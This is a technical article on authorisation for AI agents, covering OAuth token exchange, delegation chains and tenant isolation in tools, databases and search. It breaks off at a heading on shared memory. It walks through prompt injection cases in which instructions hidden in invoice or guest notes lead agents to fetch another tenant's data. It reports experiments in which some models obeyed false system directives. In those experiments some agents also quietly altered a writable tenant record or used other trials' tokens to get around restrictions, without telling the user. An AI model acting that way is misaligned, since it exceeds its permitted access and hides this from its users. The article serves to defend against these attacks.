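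The developers added another claim, `authorized_scopes`, which Okta does calculate from the user's groups. Alice's contained only `booking/read`, so the booking service refused her changes. This works only if every service reads `authorized_scopes` and ignores the standard claim. A new developer who followed ordinary OAuth practice would let Alice's agent change bookings. A test with a read-only user would reveal the error, but a test with an administrator would miss it because administrators are allowed to change bookings.

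Scopes can also accumulate. When an MCP client lacks permission for an operation, it should request the new scope together with all the scopes it requested before. If the assistant reads invoices, then enters one, then sends a payment reminder, its token ends up covering all three operations, and an instruction hidden in the next invoice could get the assistant to use any of them. The rule saves users from repeated consent screens, but a host that wants narrow permissions for each task has to start again with a fresh request.

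### Several agents in a chain

The Alder Foods assistant may hand part of its work to a second agent, which matches invoices with bank payments and then calls the payments service. Under RFC 8693, a token can record this chain by placing one `act` claim inside another. The outermost claim identifies the current actor, and the claims inside it identify earlier ones.

However, the payments service must base its decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor. The standard treats earlier actors as information only, so a service must not apply a rule such as "allow this payment if the approval agent took part". This caution is justified because the steps inside the token have no signatures of their own. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a note from February 2026, points out that a compromised agent could combine tokens from different tasks into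 a chain that never happened.

Uber went beyond the standard. Its security token service issues a new token for every hop. Each token lasts minutes and is addressed to one recipient. Before issuing a token, the service checks a registry to confirm that the requesting agent may run on that machine workload. It then writes the whole verified chain, from the engineer to the latest agent, into the token, and Uber's tool gateway can use that chain in its decisions.

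The exchanges add little delay. Mathew and colleagues report that 99% of them take less than 40 milliseconds. Even if every exchange took that long, 30 in a row would add 1.2 seconds. Thousands of Uber's internal agents use the system, but the company is still moving some older ones onto the software that performs the exchanges automatically.

Uber can rely on these chains because it runs the only service allowed to issue such tokens. When agents belong to different companies, no single issuer can track the whole path. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles one hop well but that no deployed standard provides a way to verify longer chains.

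### Chains that can only lose rights

Recording who took part does not limit what the last agent can do. Each handoff should also reduce the available rights, or at least never increase them. If $A_0$ is the clerk's entitlement and $C_k$ is the ceiling of the $k$-th agent, then

$$A_k = A_{k-1} \cap C_k$$

Suppose the clerk can read and enter invoices, and the assistant can do both. The matching agent can read invoices and approve payments. Only permission to read invoices remains at the end of the chain, because the clerk can't approve payments and the matching agent can't enter invoices. If the matching agent used all of its own rights instead, the clerk's assistant could get a payment approved just by asking, which would recreate the confused deputy problem one step further along the chain.

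RFC 8693 permits this narrowing but does not require it. An authorisation server can't always check it by comparing scope names, because services may name their scopes differently. TravelBot's first token contains `gateway/invoke`, and its second contains `booking/read` and `booking/write`. The exchange may be proper even though the second list isn't a subset of the first. To check it, the server needs a policy that relates one service's scopes to the other's.

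Macaroons, a token design that researchers at Google described in 2014, build the narrowing into the token. A holder can add a restriction, such as "only invoice 1182", without contacting the issuer. Each restriction $r_k$ changes the token's authentication code:

$$s_k = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{k-1}, r_k)$$

HMAC is a function that mixes a secret key with a message and is impractical to reverse. The holder passes on $s_k$, the value calculated after $k$ restrictions, but not $s_{k-1}$. The next agent can calculate $s_{k+1}$ to add another restriction, but it can't recover $s_{k-1}$ to remove the last one. The service that issued the original secret repeats the calculation from the start and enforces every restriction. Adoption is difficult because each service must interpret the restrictions, which business software built for OAuth tokens won't do.

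Work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has concentrated on recording the chain of actors. The IETF draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving a chain across several exchanges. In its stricter options, every actor signs its own step and each step is cryptographically tied to those before it, which would make a spliced chain detectable. Other options hide some actors from the recipient for privacy. These additions prove who took part, but a chain could pass every signature check and still gain rights along the way unless the issuer forbids it.

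The proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard. An April version was addressed to the IETF's SPICE group, and the June version, which expires on 17 December 2026, moved to the OAuth group. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for the `act` claim across several kinds of token. Its April version was due to expire on 1 November. Drafts expire after six months unless their authors update them, so these dates don't show whether a proposal is succeeding.

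The IETF's Transaction Tokens draft would make the user's identity and authorisation context available to every program in a chain of calls, according to Cerbos' *Multi-hop delegation for AI agents, and how the consent chain gets lost*. For now, a service that needs protection has to enforce the narrowing of rights in its own authorisation server. It can also cap the number of handoffs, as T-Systems' *OBO Token Exchange* does, with default limits of three to five depending on the kind of work. A cap keeps chains short enough to investigate, but even a single handoff can pass on too many rights.

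### Work that continues without the user

Suppose the clerk wants a list of overdue invoices every Monday at 6 a.m. A token exchange needs a valid token for the clerk, and in AWS's example set-up the sign-in token lasts 60 minutes by default. An exchange can support a background call shortly after the clerk's request, but by Monday morning the host will no longer have a valid token to exchange.

In OAuth, a program can use a longer-lived credential called a refresh token to obtain new access tokens. Authorisation servers don't usually issue one during a token exchange, but RFC 8693 allows it for work that continues after the user leaves. MCP clients may also request one but can't assume they will get it. A stolen refresh token is much more useful to an attacker than a five-minute access token, so the host should store it away from the agent and limit it to obtaining narrowly scoped access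 tokens.

For the Monday list, it is safer to store a permission that specifies the clerk, the agent, Alder Foods, the single operation `invoices:read` and an end date. Each week the authorisation server confirms that the clerk still works there and has the role, then issues a token that lasts five minutes. If the clerk has left, the job stops and an administrator is notified.

The host should not switch to the agent's own identity when the clerk's permission runs out. AWS's *GetWorkloadAccessToken* describes a separate operation for agents that act for nobody, which suits jobs like the helpdesk's nightly ticket count. If the host uses that operation as a fallback for the clerk's job, the invoice service can no longer apply the clerk's limits, and the agent may gain access just when the clerk's permission ends.

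For steps that need fresh approval, the host can ask the user on their phone through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard. Otsuka and colleagues reasonably doubt that this can keep up with autonomous agents. If a weekly job pauses for approval on each of 200 invoices, the clerk will soon approve them without reading. The clerk is more likely to check a single request to approve a fixed list of all 200, provided the service blocks payment of any other invoice.

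### Rights that end during a task

Suppose an administrator at Alder Foods removes the clerk's access while the agent is halfway through a long job. The host has already exchanged the clerk's token for others. RFC 8693 does not link the new tokens to the original, so cancelling the original does not generally cancel the others.

How much the agent can still do depends on how long its tokens last. The examples in the standard and in AWS's two guides have very different lifetimes. If an agent makes two calls a second with a token issued just before the removal, it can make this many further calls:

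| Example | Lifetime | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
| A token in RFC 8693 | 60 seconds | 120 |
| AWS's database credentials | 900 seconds | 1,800 |
| TravelBot's sample token | 3,600 seconds | 7,200 |

Credential lifetimes can also add up. In AWS's database example, the credential service checks whether the sign-in token has expired, but not whether the employee has changed departments. If the sign-in token lasts 60 minutes, the host could obtain database credentials in the last minute and use them for another 15, for a total of about 75 minutes. An authorisation server can prevent this by never letting a new token expire later than the one it came from, or by checking the user's current status at every exchange.

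Shorter-lived tokens reduce the delay before a permission change takes effect, and Uber's figures suggest that frequent token exchanges are practical. Looking up the clerk's role on every call reduces the delay further, because the invoice service can refuse the next request even if the token is still valid. TravelBot lacks this advantage because it writes Alice's permissions into her token. If Acme moves a full-access user to the read-only group, that user's agent can keep changing bookings until the token expires, up to an hour later.

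For actions such as payments, the service can also check with the authorisation server that the token is still active before it proceeds. This adds a network request and requires the authorisation server to be available. If the server doesn't respond, the service should hold the payment.

Cancelling access stops new calls, but the invoices the agent has already read remain in the model's input and perhaps in its stored memory. When the administrator removes the clerk, the host should therefore end the run, delete its tokens and withhold any unfinished answer. It should also stop any second agent still working for the clerk.

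## Removing the choice of tenant from the agent's tools

The delegation token in the Alder Foods example contains a `tenant` claim, so the invoice service gets the company whose books it should search from the token, not from the model. Many services instead let the model name the tenant in each tool call, and the server checks that the caller has rights there. This check stops the agent from reaching companies where the caller has no rights, but if the caller has rights in several companies, the agent can still reach ones the caller isn't working on.

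### How injected text passes the check

The `search_invoices` tool takes a supplier and a status. In the usual design it would also take a `tenant_id`. The server would look up the caller's tenants, confirm that the requested one is among them and return its invoices.

In Model Context Protocol's own example of a service with many tenants, the tool takes a tenant ID, and the client copies it into a request header so that the network can route the call to that tenant's servers. The standard warns that a model may influence the ID and requires the server to check it against the signed-in user's permissions. The server must also reject a call if the header and the body don't match. An injected instruction can pass both checks by naming another of the user's tenants, because the user has permission to use that tenant and the header is copied from what the model wrote.

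Suppose a bookkeeper has 40 client companies on the accounting service, each with 500 invoices, and is working on Alder Foods. A note on a Harlow Supplies invoice contains an instruction to also fetch the invoices belonging to another client, a bakery. The model writes a call with `tenant_id` set to the bakery. Because the bookkeeper does work for the bakery, the server accepts the call and returns the invoices, even though Harlow Supplies may never have dealt with the bakery.

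Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, trace the problem to an assumption that developers rarely state. In an ordinary web application, the code determines which tenant a request names. An attacker who wants a different tenant has to change that code or steal the user's credential. A model chooses the argument based on everything in its input, including text that outsiders wrote. If $T_{caller}$ is the set of tenants where the caller has rights, one successful injection can reach

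$$\bigcup_{t \in T_{caller}} \mathrm{Rows}(t)$$

For the bookkeeper, that is 40 × 500 = 20,000 invoices instead of 500. For a clerk who works only at Alder Foods, the two figures are the same. Baig and colleagues studied a hotel management system where most users had rights at few properties, but managers of large portfolios had rights at many more. An attacker gains most by reaching an agent that works for such a manager.

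### The stochastic deputy

Baig and colleagues call an agent in this position a stochastic deputy, a variant of Hardy's confused deputy. A deputy is stochastic if it meets three conditions:

1. It holds authority over more resources than the current request needs, and it selects which of them to use.
2. Nothing guarantees that its selection is correct, and the same input may lead to different selections.
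3. It receives instructions and data through one channel, so anyone whose text it reads can compete with its user.

Hardy's compiler also held more authority than a request needed, but its programmers could work out from its code what it would do with any file name. Developers can't do this with a model, and neither better instructions nor testing can rule out a wrong choice. Baig and colleagues conclude that a security argument should not depend on the deputy behaving correctly.

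The name overemphasizes randomness. A model that always gave the same output for the same input could still follow the note on the Harlow invoice, so the shared channel causes most of the harm. The remedy is also closer to Hardy's than the definition implies, because a token that names one tenant works much like a capability for one file.

### The same tool without a tenant argument

The change to the tool is small:

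```text
Before:  search_invoices(tenant_id, supplier, status)
After:   search_invoices(supplier, status)
```

In the second version, the server reads the tenant from the signed token, which the host attaches after the model writes the call. An attacker who controls every word of the call still can't ask for the bakery's invoices, because the tool has no field for a tenant. If the model adds a `tenant_id` anyway, the server should refuse the call and log it, since no legitimate call needs one.

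Other arguments can select a tenant indirectly. For example, a `get_invoice` tool might take an invoice number, and that invoice might belong to another tenant. The server must search only the invoices of the tenant named in the token. File paths, web addresses and the IDs of saved reports need the same restriction. A tool that accepts any database query is harder to restrict, because the query can name a tenant.

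The tools in Supabase's MCP server normally take a `project_id`. When a developer confines the server to one project, the server removes account-wide tools, such as the one that lists all projects, and the client library can drop `project_id` from the tool definitions. The developer sets the project in the server's web address, so this limit is only as secure as the configuration that contains the address. The limit also doesn't separate tenants within a project. If an application keeps all its customers' data in one project's database, an agent can still use the raw query tool to request any customer's data.

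Services that can't easily rewrite their queries can keep the tenant parameter but stop the model from filling it. Google's *AuthServices* describes "authenticated parameters" for its database tool server, which replaces the value in the call with a claim from the user's token. Genkit's guide *MCP Toolbox for Databases* has an example that binds `tenantId` to the token's tenant claim. Developers have to configure the binding for each tool, so a tool they overlook may still take its tenant from the model.

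### Reading the tenant from a token

The server still needs code that reads the token correctly. In the hotel system, the token lists the user's groups, and a group's name contains a tenant number. Baig and colleagues found two defects in the code that interpreted these names.

The first involved Python's usual pattern for a digit, which also matches digits from other scripts, such as Devanagari. Python then converts these to ordinary integers, so group names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same tenant. The corrected code accepts only the digits 0 to 9 and rejects leading zeros.

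The other defect was in how the code handled malformed entries. If it skips one, the user silently loses some access and staff are slow to find out why, so the code now refuses the token. It makes an exception for groups that don't claim to grant any rights. An administrator can add someone to such a group with one wrong click, and refusing the token had locked a real user out.

The server must also ignore any other identity stated in the request. The hotel system's proxy deletes all identity headers that a client sends. A configuration service described by AWS takes the tenant ID only from a validated token, never from request parameters.

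AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants* is less strict. In its example, a healthcare assistant serves many clinics, and each user's sign-in token names one clinic. The agent's code copies the clinic into a header, and the tool that looks up patients trusts that header. AWS's reason is that only authenticated requests get past the gateway in front of the tool. But authenticating a request doesn't show that the clinic in its header matches the clinic in the token.

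An injected instruction can't change the header through a tool call, because the agent's code writes it. A bug in that code could still change it, and so could an attacker able to run programs where that code runs. The gateway could prevent such changes from taking effect by overwriting the header with the clinic from the token it has validated. In one of the article's code samples, though, the gateway authenticates the agent's AWS role instead of the user's token, which would leave the header as the only evidence of which clinic the user belongs to.

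The healthcare example also lets the model supply the time of day to an access rule. Clinics on the basic plan may look up patients only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., and the rule reads the hour from the tool call. The agent is supposed to get the hour from a clock tool, but at midnight an injected instruction could make it report 10 a.m. instead. The gateway should take the hour from its own clock, for the same reason it should take the clinic from the token.

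### When one user works for several tenants

Removing the argument confines the agent to the current tenant only if the token lists no other tenants. Suppose the bookkeeper's token lists all 40 clients and the server searches every tenant on the list. An ordinary call for overdue invoices would then return data from all 40 companies, and an attacker wouldn't need to name any of them.

The security argument in *The Stochastic Deputy* shows only that the agent can't read beyond the tenants in the user's credential, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that these may include more than the one intended for a session. The ordinary check on `tenant_id` gives the same protection if every tool applies it correctly. When a tool has to work on one of several tenants, the paper's design has the agent choose from a list of the user's tenants, and the server checks the choice. An injected instruction can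 influence that choice as easily as it could influence the value of `tenant_id`.

It is safer for the user to choose outside the conversation:

1. The bookkeeper signs in, and an ordinary page lists the 40 clients. The bookkeeper clicks the bakery.
2. The host asks the authorisation server for a token for the bakery. The server confirms that the bookkeeper has a role there and issues a token whose only tenant is the bakery.
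3. The host starts a new session with the model and offers it tools that have no tenant argument.
4. Each service reads the tenant from the token. If the host exchanges the token for another one, the authorisation server copies the tenant across unchanged.
5. To work on Alder Foods, the bookkeeper clicks its name. The host ends the session, deletes the token and starts again from step 2.

The tenant in step 2 has to come from the user's click. If the host takes it from the model's output, the agent is choosing the tenant again. When the bookkeeper types "Now do the bakery", the agent can open the list of clients, but the bookkeeper has to select one. The click also has to trigger a new token or a fresh check of the old one. NHIMG, an industry site on machine identities, warns that tenant controls tend to fail when a web page's tenant picker directs the server without either step.

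The new session in step 5 matters as much as the new token. If the host kept the old conversation, the note from Harlow Supplies would still be in the model's input when the agent gained access to the bakery's books, and the agent could copy figures from Alder Foods into the bakery's records.

Some users never need the list. A helpdesk clerk selects a tenant by opening a ticket, because each ticket's record has a field for the company it belongs to. The host should read that field and ignore any company named in the ticket's text. A service can also tie each account to a single tenant. In AWS's configuration service, an account's tenant can't be changed. That suits a clerk with one employer, but the bookkeeper would need 40 accounts.

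Comparing tenants becomes slower. If the bookkeeper wants the overdue total for every client, the host can start a separate run for each one, as in the helpdesk's nightly job, and an ordinary program can put the totals in a table. The program should accept only a number from each run, so that text from one client never enters a session for another.

### Keeping the chosen tenant without an MCP session

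Developers might once have stored the chosen tenant in an MCP session, but the July version of the standard removed sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Sessions were a poor place to store it because clients kept them open for different lengths of time. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one session for as long as they ran. ChatGPT would have lost the tenant before the next call, and a desktop program could have applied one conversation's tenant to all the others.

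The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, recommends that developers replace "setter" tools with ordinary request arguments. This is reasonable advice for a date range, but a developer who applied it to `set_tenant` would still let the agent choose the tenant, through a `tenant_id` argument.

The current standard lets developers avoid this design. Each request carries its own credentials, and a server may list different tools for different credentials. The server can therefore read the tenant from the request's token and offer tools that have no tenant argument.

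### An experiment with 373 trials

Baig and colleagues tested the effect of the tenant argument in 373 trials with real hotel data. Three of the four researchers work for the company that runs the system. In the attack trials, the agent worked for a user who had rights at three hotels and was working on one of them. The researchers compared three arrangements:

- **Argument present:** The reservation tool took a hotel ID, and the server returned data for any hotel where the user had rights.
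- **Prompt rule:** The tool was the same, but the agent also had a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data.
- **Argument removed:** The tool had no hotel ID, and the server took the hotel from a session record.

The attacks took three forms. In the first, the user made a plausible request for another hotel's figures to prepare a comparison. In the second, the user's message contained a false system directive claiming special authority. In the third, the tool returned a guest note containing an indirect injection. A few control trials had no attack. The researchers counted a leak whenever the server logged a tool returning another hotel's data, regardless of what the agent said it had done.

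They used eight model configurations from five providers. With the argument present, the agents leaked data in these shares of the trials:

| Model | Plausible request | False directive | Guest note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
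| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 26 of 41 | 37 of 66 | 9 of 66 |

The agents asked for another hotel's data in 26 of the 41 trials with a plausible request, and the server supplied it all 26 times. It also granted all 46 requests that agents made after an injection. The researchers had written the server to accept any hotel on the user's list, so it was bound to supply the data. The trials therefore measured how often each model would ask for it. The three GPT-5.6 models never did. Claude Opus 5 ignored every injection but fetched the other hotel's data in response to every plausible request. Several agents questioned authorisation and then supplied the figures anyway.

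Those 26 cases may not count as leaks, because the user had rights at all three hotels and had asked for the comparison. A manager might consider the result good service. The cases still show that neither the model nor the server could distinguish an honest comparison from a dishonest one. The 46 leaks after an injection are better evidence of harm.

### Results with the argument removed

After removing the argument, the researchers ran 56 trials with the plausible request, and no tool call that named another hotel succeeded. Agents visibly tried to get the other hotel's data in 24 trials. The true number may be higher, because a valid MCP call could not name another hotel and so would not show an attempt to reach one.

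Data still leaked in 12 of the 56 trials. The test software had left the record of the current hotel writable, and agents with wider access to the machine altered it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 11 of its 13 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 1 of 13, and none of the agents told the user.

Baig and colleagues first suspected that the wider access explained the difference between models, but when they tested Claude Opus 5, it leaked nothing in 15 trials with that access and 15 without it. The GPT-5.6 models also had the access and didn't use it this way. Developers can prevent an agent from altering the record by removing the access. If they leave it in place, the outcome depends on the model, and they can't be sure how the next one will behave.

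A signed token would have blocked these changes. The company's live server rejected every altered or badly signed token that the researchers sent. They didn't run agents against a server that combined signed tokens with the new tool, so nobody has tested the full recommended design with agents.

A signature also doesn't stop an agent from presenting someone else's valid token. Some agents in the experiment used a record that belonged to another trial, and the log attributed their actions to that trial. The researchers had to identify these cases by their timestamps. The host should therefore keep tokens where the agent's tools can't read them.

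### How well the prompt rule worked

No data leaked in the 33 trials that combined the plausible request with the short prompt rule. Those trials included only Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models. The GPT-5.6 models hadn't leaked anything without the rule, so the evidence that it works comes from Claude, which leaked data in all 18 trials without the rule and in none of the 18 with it. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had obeyed every false directive, weren't tested with the rule.

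The paper is inconsistent about whether the server would also have refused these requests. According to its description of the experiment, the agents with the prompt rule used the same server as the agents without it, and that server would have returned the other hotel's data. One passage in the results and a figure caption imply that the server would have refused. No agent with the rule tried to read another hotel's data in the attack trials, so the counts are consistent with both accounts. The description of the experiment is probably right, in which case the models prevented the leaks by not requesting the data.

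Baig and colleagues also report no leaks in 108 injection trials that used either the prompt rule or the tool without the argument. They take this as evidence that the new tool withstands injection, but the trials used only Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, which had resisted the same injections with the argument present. There would probably have been no leaks with any tool. Testing the new tool with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been more useful.

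The samples are small, with four trials for each of the two smallest models, and all the data comes from one hotel system. The main reason to remove the argument is therefore that a call with no tenant field can't select a tenant, whichever model writes it. A prompt rule has to be tested again whenever the service changes its model, because results can differ sharply even between models from the same company. GPT-5.4-mini obeyed all 18 false directives, while the GPT-5.6 models obeyed none of 15.

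A service can combine the rule, which reduces the number of attempts, with the missing argument, which makes the remaining attempts fail. The server then has to apply the token's tenant to every table in a query. This was difficult in the hotel system because some of its records referred to records owned by other tenants.

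## Enforcing the tenant boundary in databases, search and memory

Reading the tenant from a signed token protects data only if a program then limits every query to that tenant. Suppose the invoice service correctly reads `alder-foods` from the clerk's token, but a developer adds a tool whose database query lacks the condition `tenant_id = 'alder-foods'`. The query returns every company's invoices without an error, and the host adds them to the model's input.

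### Where the filter can sit

Developers can write the tenant condition into every tool, into one shared module that builds all the queries, or into the database.

If each of 30 tools reads 20 tables, developers could forget the condition in up to 600 places. Baig and colleagues point out that each omission leaks data silently.

Their hotel system uses a shared query builder instead. Developers can't create a builder without a list of permitted tenants, and the builder adds the tenant condition to every query. The function that runs queries accepts only what the builder produces, so a tool that passes it raw SQL (the database query language) crashes. But the system's database login can read every row, so any code that opens its own connection can too.

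A database can enforce the filter through views, which are stored queries that programs use like tables. The application's login has permission to read the views but not the tables behind them, and each view returns only rows that belong to the session's tenants. Row-level security applies the same filter without a separate view for each table.

| Where the filter sits | A developer forgets it in a new tool | Code reaches the database by another route |
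|---|---|---|
| In every tool | The tool returns every tenant's rows | The code can read every tenant's rows |
| In a shared query builder | The tool crashes | The code can read every tenant's rows |
| In database views | The view applies the filter anyway | The database refuses access to the tables |
| In row-level security | The database applies the filter anyway | The database still applies the filter |

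The last two rows apply only if the other route uses the same restricted login. An administrator's login would defeat both controls, as the exempt credential did in the Supabase demonstration.

The hotel company runs the builder in production because its database, MySQL, has no built-in row-level security, and adding views would have required a formal change to the live database. It has tried the views only on a local copy. The software won't start until an operator chooses one of the two methods, so nobody can end up with the weaker one by accident.

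### A row-level security policy at work

In PostgreSQL, an open-source database, the accounting service could protect its invoices like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE invoices FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY current_tenant ON invoices
  USING (tenant_id = current_setting('app.tenant'));
```

The `FORCE` line applies the policy to the table's owner, who would otherwise be exempt. The policy shows a row only if the row's tenant matches the `app.tenant` setting. PostgreSQL applies the same test to new and changed rows, so the agent can't enter an invoice under another company's name either.

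When the clerk asks for overdue invoices from Harlow Supplies, the query goes through these steps:

1. The invoice service validates the token and reads `alder-foods` from it.
2. It opens a transaction, which is a group of database commands that succeed or fail together, and runs `SET LOCAL app.tenant = 'alder-foods'`.
3. It runs the tool's query, which asks for invoices where the supplier is Harlow Supplies and the status is overdue. The query doesn't mention a tenant.
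4. PostgreSQL adds the policy's condition and returns the rows that satisfy both.
5. The transaction ends, and the setting lapses with it.

| Invoice | Tenant | Supplier | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1182 | alder-foods | Harlow Supplies | overdue | Returned |
| 1183 | alder-foods | Harlow Supplies | paid | Excluded by the query |
| 2207 | bakery | Harlow Supplies | overdue | Excluded by the policy |

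If an attacker adds `OR tenant_id = 'bakery'` to the query's conditions, invoice 2207 stays hidden, because every row must satisfy the policy as well as the query. Baig and colleagues ran a similar test on the hotel system's builder. They gave it four conditions written to widen the search, and it returned only the permitted tenant's rows each time.

### Joined tables

A query often combines rows from several tables (a join), and a filter on one table does not restrict the others. In the hotel system, a query for reservations might also fetch each guest's name and telephone number from a customer table. If only the reservations table has a tenant filter, the customer details can come from any hotel.

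This matters when records refer to each other across tenants. The hotels share a guest registry, so a booking at one hotel can point to a customer record that another hotel created. Baig and colleagues found that about two fifths of the relationships they audited crossed tenants at least once. Every crossing record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number. The worst relationship crossed tenants in 15.72% of rows, while another from the same table did so in only 0.0014%, so developers can't estimate the risk without checking each relationship.

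The hotel system's builder now requires developers to declare each join, and it adds a condition that both rows must belong to the same tenant. With row-level security, every table that holds tenant data needs its own policy. Either remedy can prevent a hotel from seeing the details of a guest it is expecting if another hotel owns the record. It is cleaner for each hotel to keep its own copy of the details it needs.

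Before the change, the audit log recorded only the first table in a query, so a leak through a join would have left no record of the customer table.

### Reused connections

Services usually reuse a pool of open database connections because opening a new one takes time. If the service sets the tenant for a whole connection and fails to reset it, the next request on that connection runs with the previous user's tenant. Every query is correct, and Baig and colleagues note that the audit trail would not reveal the leak. `SET LOCAL` prevents this because the setting ends with the transaction. If no tenant is set for a later query, it fails or returns no rows.

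ChatGPT had a different fault with pooled connections in March 2023. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that ChatGPT's servers kept user information in a cache, a store of recently used data, and reached it through a shared pool of connections. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. Usually this caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data was of the expected type and looked valid.

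Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. The fault may also have exposed payment details, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed far fewer people actually had their details revealed to someone else.

A tenant filter wouldn't have stopped this, because the cache lookup was correct but its result went to the wrong request. OpenAI fixed the library and added a check that the returned data belongs to the user who requested it. An agent's host can do the same if each row includes its tenant. Before passing a row to the model, the host can compare that tenant with the one in the token.

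### A tenant setting that the application can change

The filter also depends on who can change the session's tenant. SQL Server can make that value read-only until the connection closes, but in MySQL the application can reassign it at any time.

The PostgreSQL policy above has the same weakness if the agent has a tool that runs any SQL it writes. An injected instruction could make the agent run `SET app.tenant = 'bakery'` and then read the bakery's invoices. The policy is safe with `search_invoices`, because that tool accepts only a supplier and a status. If an agent needs to write its own SQL, the service can give each tenant a separate database login and have the policy check the login instead of the setting. A service with 3,000 tenants would then have to manage 3,000 logins.

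### Empty lists and missing tenants

A query builder that accepts a list of tenants must also handle an empty list. Code like this is dangerous:

```python
if tenants:
    add_tenant_filter(query, tenants)
```

When an employee loses access to every tenant, their tenant list is empty, so the code skips the filter and they can read everything. For an empty list, the hotel system's builder instead adds the condition `1 = 0`, which no row can satisfy.

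Rows without a tenant cause the opposite problem. In one busy table of the hotel system, more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant, so the filter hid them from everyone. Hiding them leaks nothing, but an agent that was asked for a total would calculate it from less than a quarter of the table and might not mention that rows were missing.

### What the filter costs

Baig and colleagues measured three large delays on a copy of the live hotel database.

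| Comparison | Median time | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two ways of testing whether a row's tenant is on a list of three | 5,781 ms and 101 ms, a 57-fold difference | The slow method wraps the tenant column in a function, so the database reads the whole index instead of jumping to the matching entries |
| The builder's query for 10 tenants and for 15 | 1,065 ms and 10,005 ms | At 15 tenants, the database stops using the tenant index and searches through an index of deletion dates |
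| A new connection for every request | 638 ms, compared with 30 ms for a typical query | Each request has to connect, set up encryption, log in and set the tenant |

The fast method in the first row treats the list of tenants as a small table and joins it to the data. The method fits inside a view, but the deployed builder doesn't use it, so the views were faster as well as safer. For 20 tenants, a query took 1,549 ms through the views and 10,117 ms through the builder.

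Most of these delays come from the hotel database's indexes and network, so delays in other services will probably differ. About a fifth of the tables the agent could use had no tenant index, and the fast method didn't help on those. An index on both tenant and deletion date would probably remove the jump between 10 and 15 tenants, but the researchers couldn't add one to their read-only copy. The connection time included VPN overhead, and a server next to its database would connect faster.

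The company had avoided pooling because a mistake in resetting the tenant would silently leak data. After measuring the overhead, Baig and colleagues recommended reconsidering pooling, with the tenant reset whenever a request takes a connection.

A token that names only one tenant keeps the list short, but developers still need to measure their queries. With one tenant, the builder took 1,378 ms, longer than with 10, because the database used yet another query plan. The views took 186 ms.

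### Document search

Agents often look for answers in contracts, manuals and emails. The search software usually splits these documents into short passages, called chunks, and ranks them by how closely they match the question. A close match does not mean the user is allowed to read the chunk. If the Alder Foods clerk asks about Harlow's payment terms, the best match may be a contract between Harlow and the bakery.

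In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested this with three fictional tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents. They compared search with and without a gate that checks whether the user is allowed to see the documents. They also compared running the agent's loop in the client, which the user may control, with running it on the server.

For each of the four combinations, they made 300 attempts to find another tenant's documents, for example by having a finance user ask for engineering documents. They also made 90 attempts using prompt injection, such as impersonating someone with a privileged role.

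| Agent loop | Gate | Ordinary attempts that leaked | Injection attempts that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 100% | 80.0% |
| Client | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Server | No | 98% | 62.2% |
| Server | Yes | 0% | 0% |

The rates were high without a gate because nothing in the search excluded other tenants' documents. Moving the loop to the server barely reduced ordinary leaks. The gate stopped those leaks wherever the loop ran, and it also stopped the injections because it did not depend on anything the model read.

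Arceo and Narsing still recommend running the loop on the server. A compromised client could skip the gated search and call an ungated one, although they didn't test such a client. The loop's location matters less for this attack if the service refuses every ungated search. In their tests, the permission checks added about 19 ms to a search, while the server-side loop added about three seconds to each answer.

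### Filtering before or after the search

A search can apply the tenant filter before ranking, so that it ranks only the chunks the user may see. It can also rank chunks from all tenants, take the best matches, and then discard the ones the user may not see.

Both methods can prevent leaks, but filtering afterwards can discard nearly everything. Arceo and Narsing measured how much of the relevant material appeared in the top five results when the search fetched five times as many chunks as it needed:

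| Chunks in the shared store | Share of relevant material found |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% |

Other tenants' chunks fill the initial results as the store grows. In a helpdesk with 200 equally large tenants, suppose that ownership has no effect on how well a chunk matches. The chance that the best 25 chunks all belong to other tenants is

$$\left(\frac{199}{200}\right)^{25} \approx 88\%$$

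The agent would then tell most users that it found nothing. Real searches should do better, because a company's questions often contain names that appear mainly in its own documents. But filtering before the search avoids the problem, and several common search databases support it. The service can then check the results again in case the search software has a bug.

Both methods need the correct tenant label on every chunk. The program that adds documents should take the label from the verified identity of whoever uploads them, and later edits should not change the label.

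A service can also give each tenant a separate store. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each department had its own document store and running copy of the model. This design stopped 92% of 55 attack tests, and the remaining risks came from misconfigured credentials and shared logs. Separate stores help only if the credentials are also separate, and the logs need the same tenant boundary as the documents.

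### Memory shared between users

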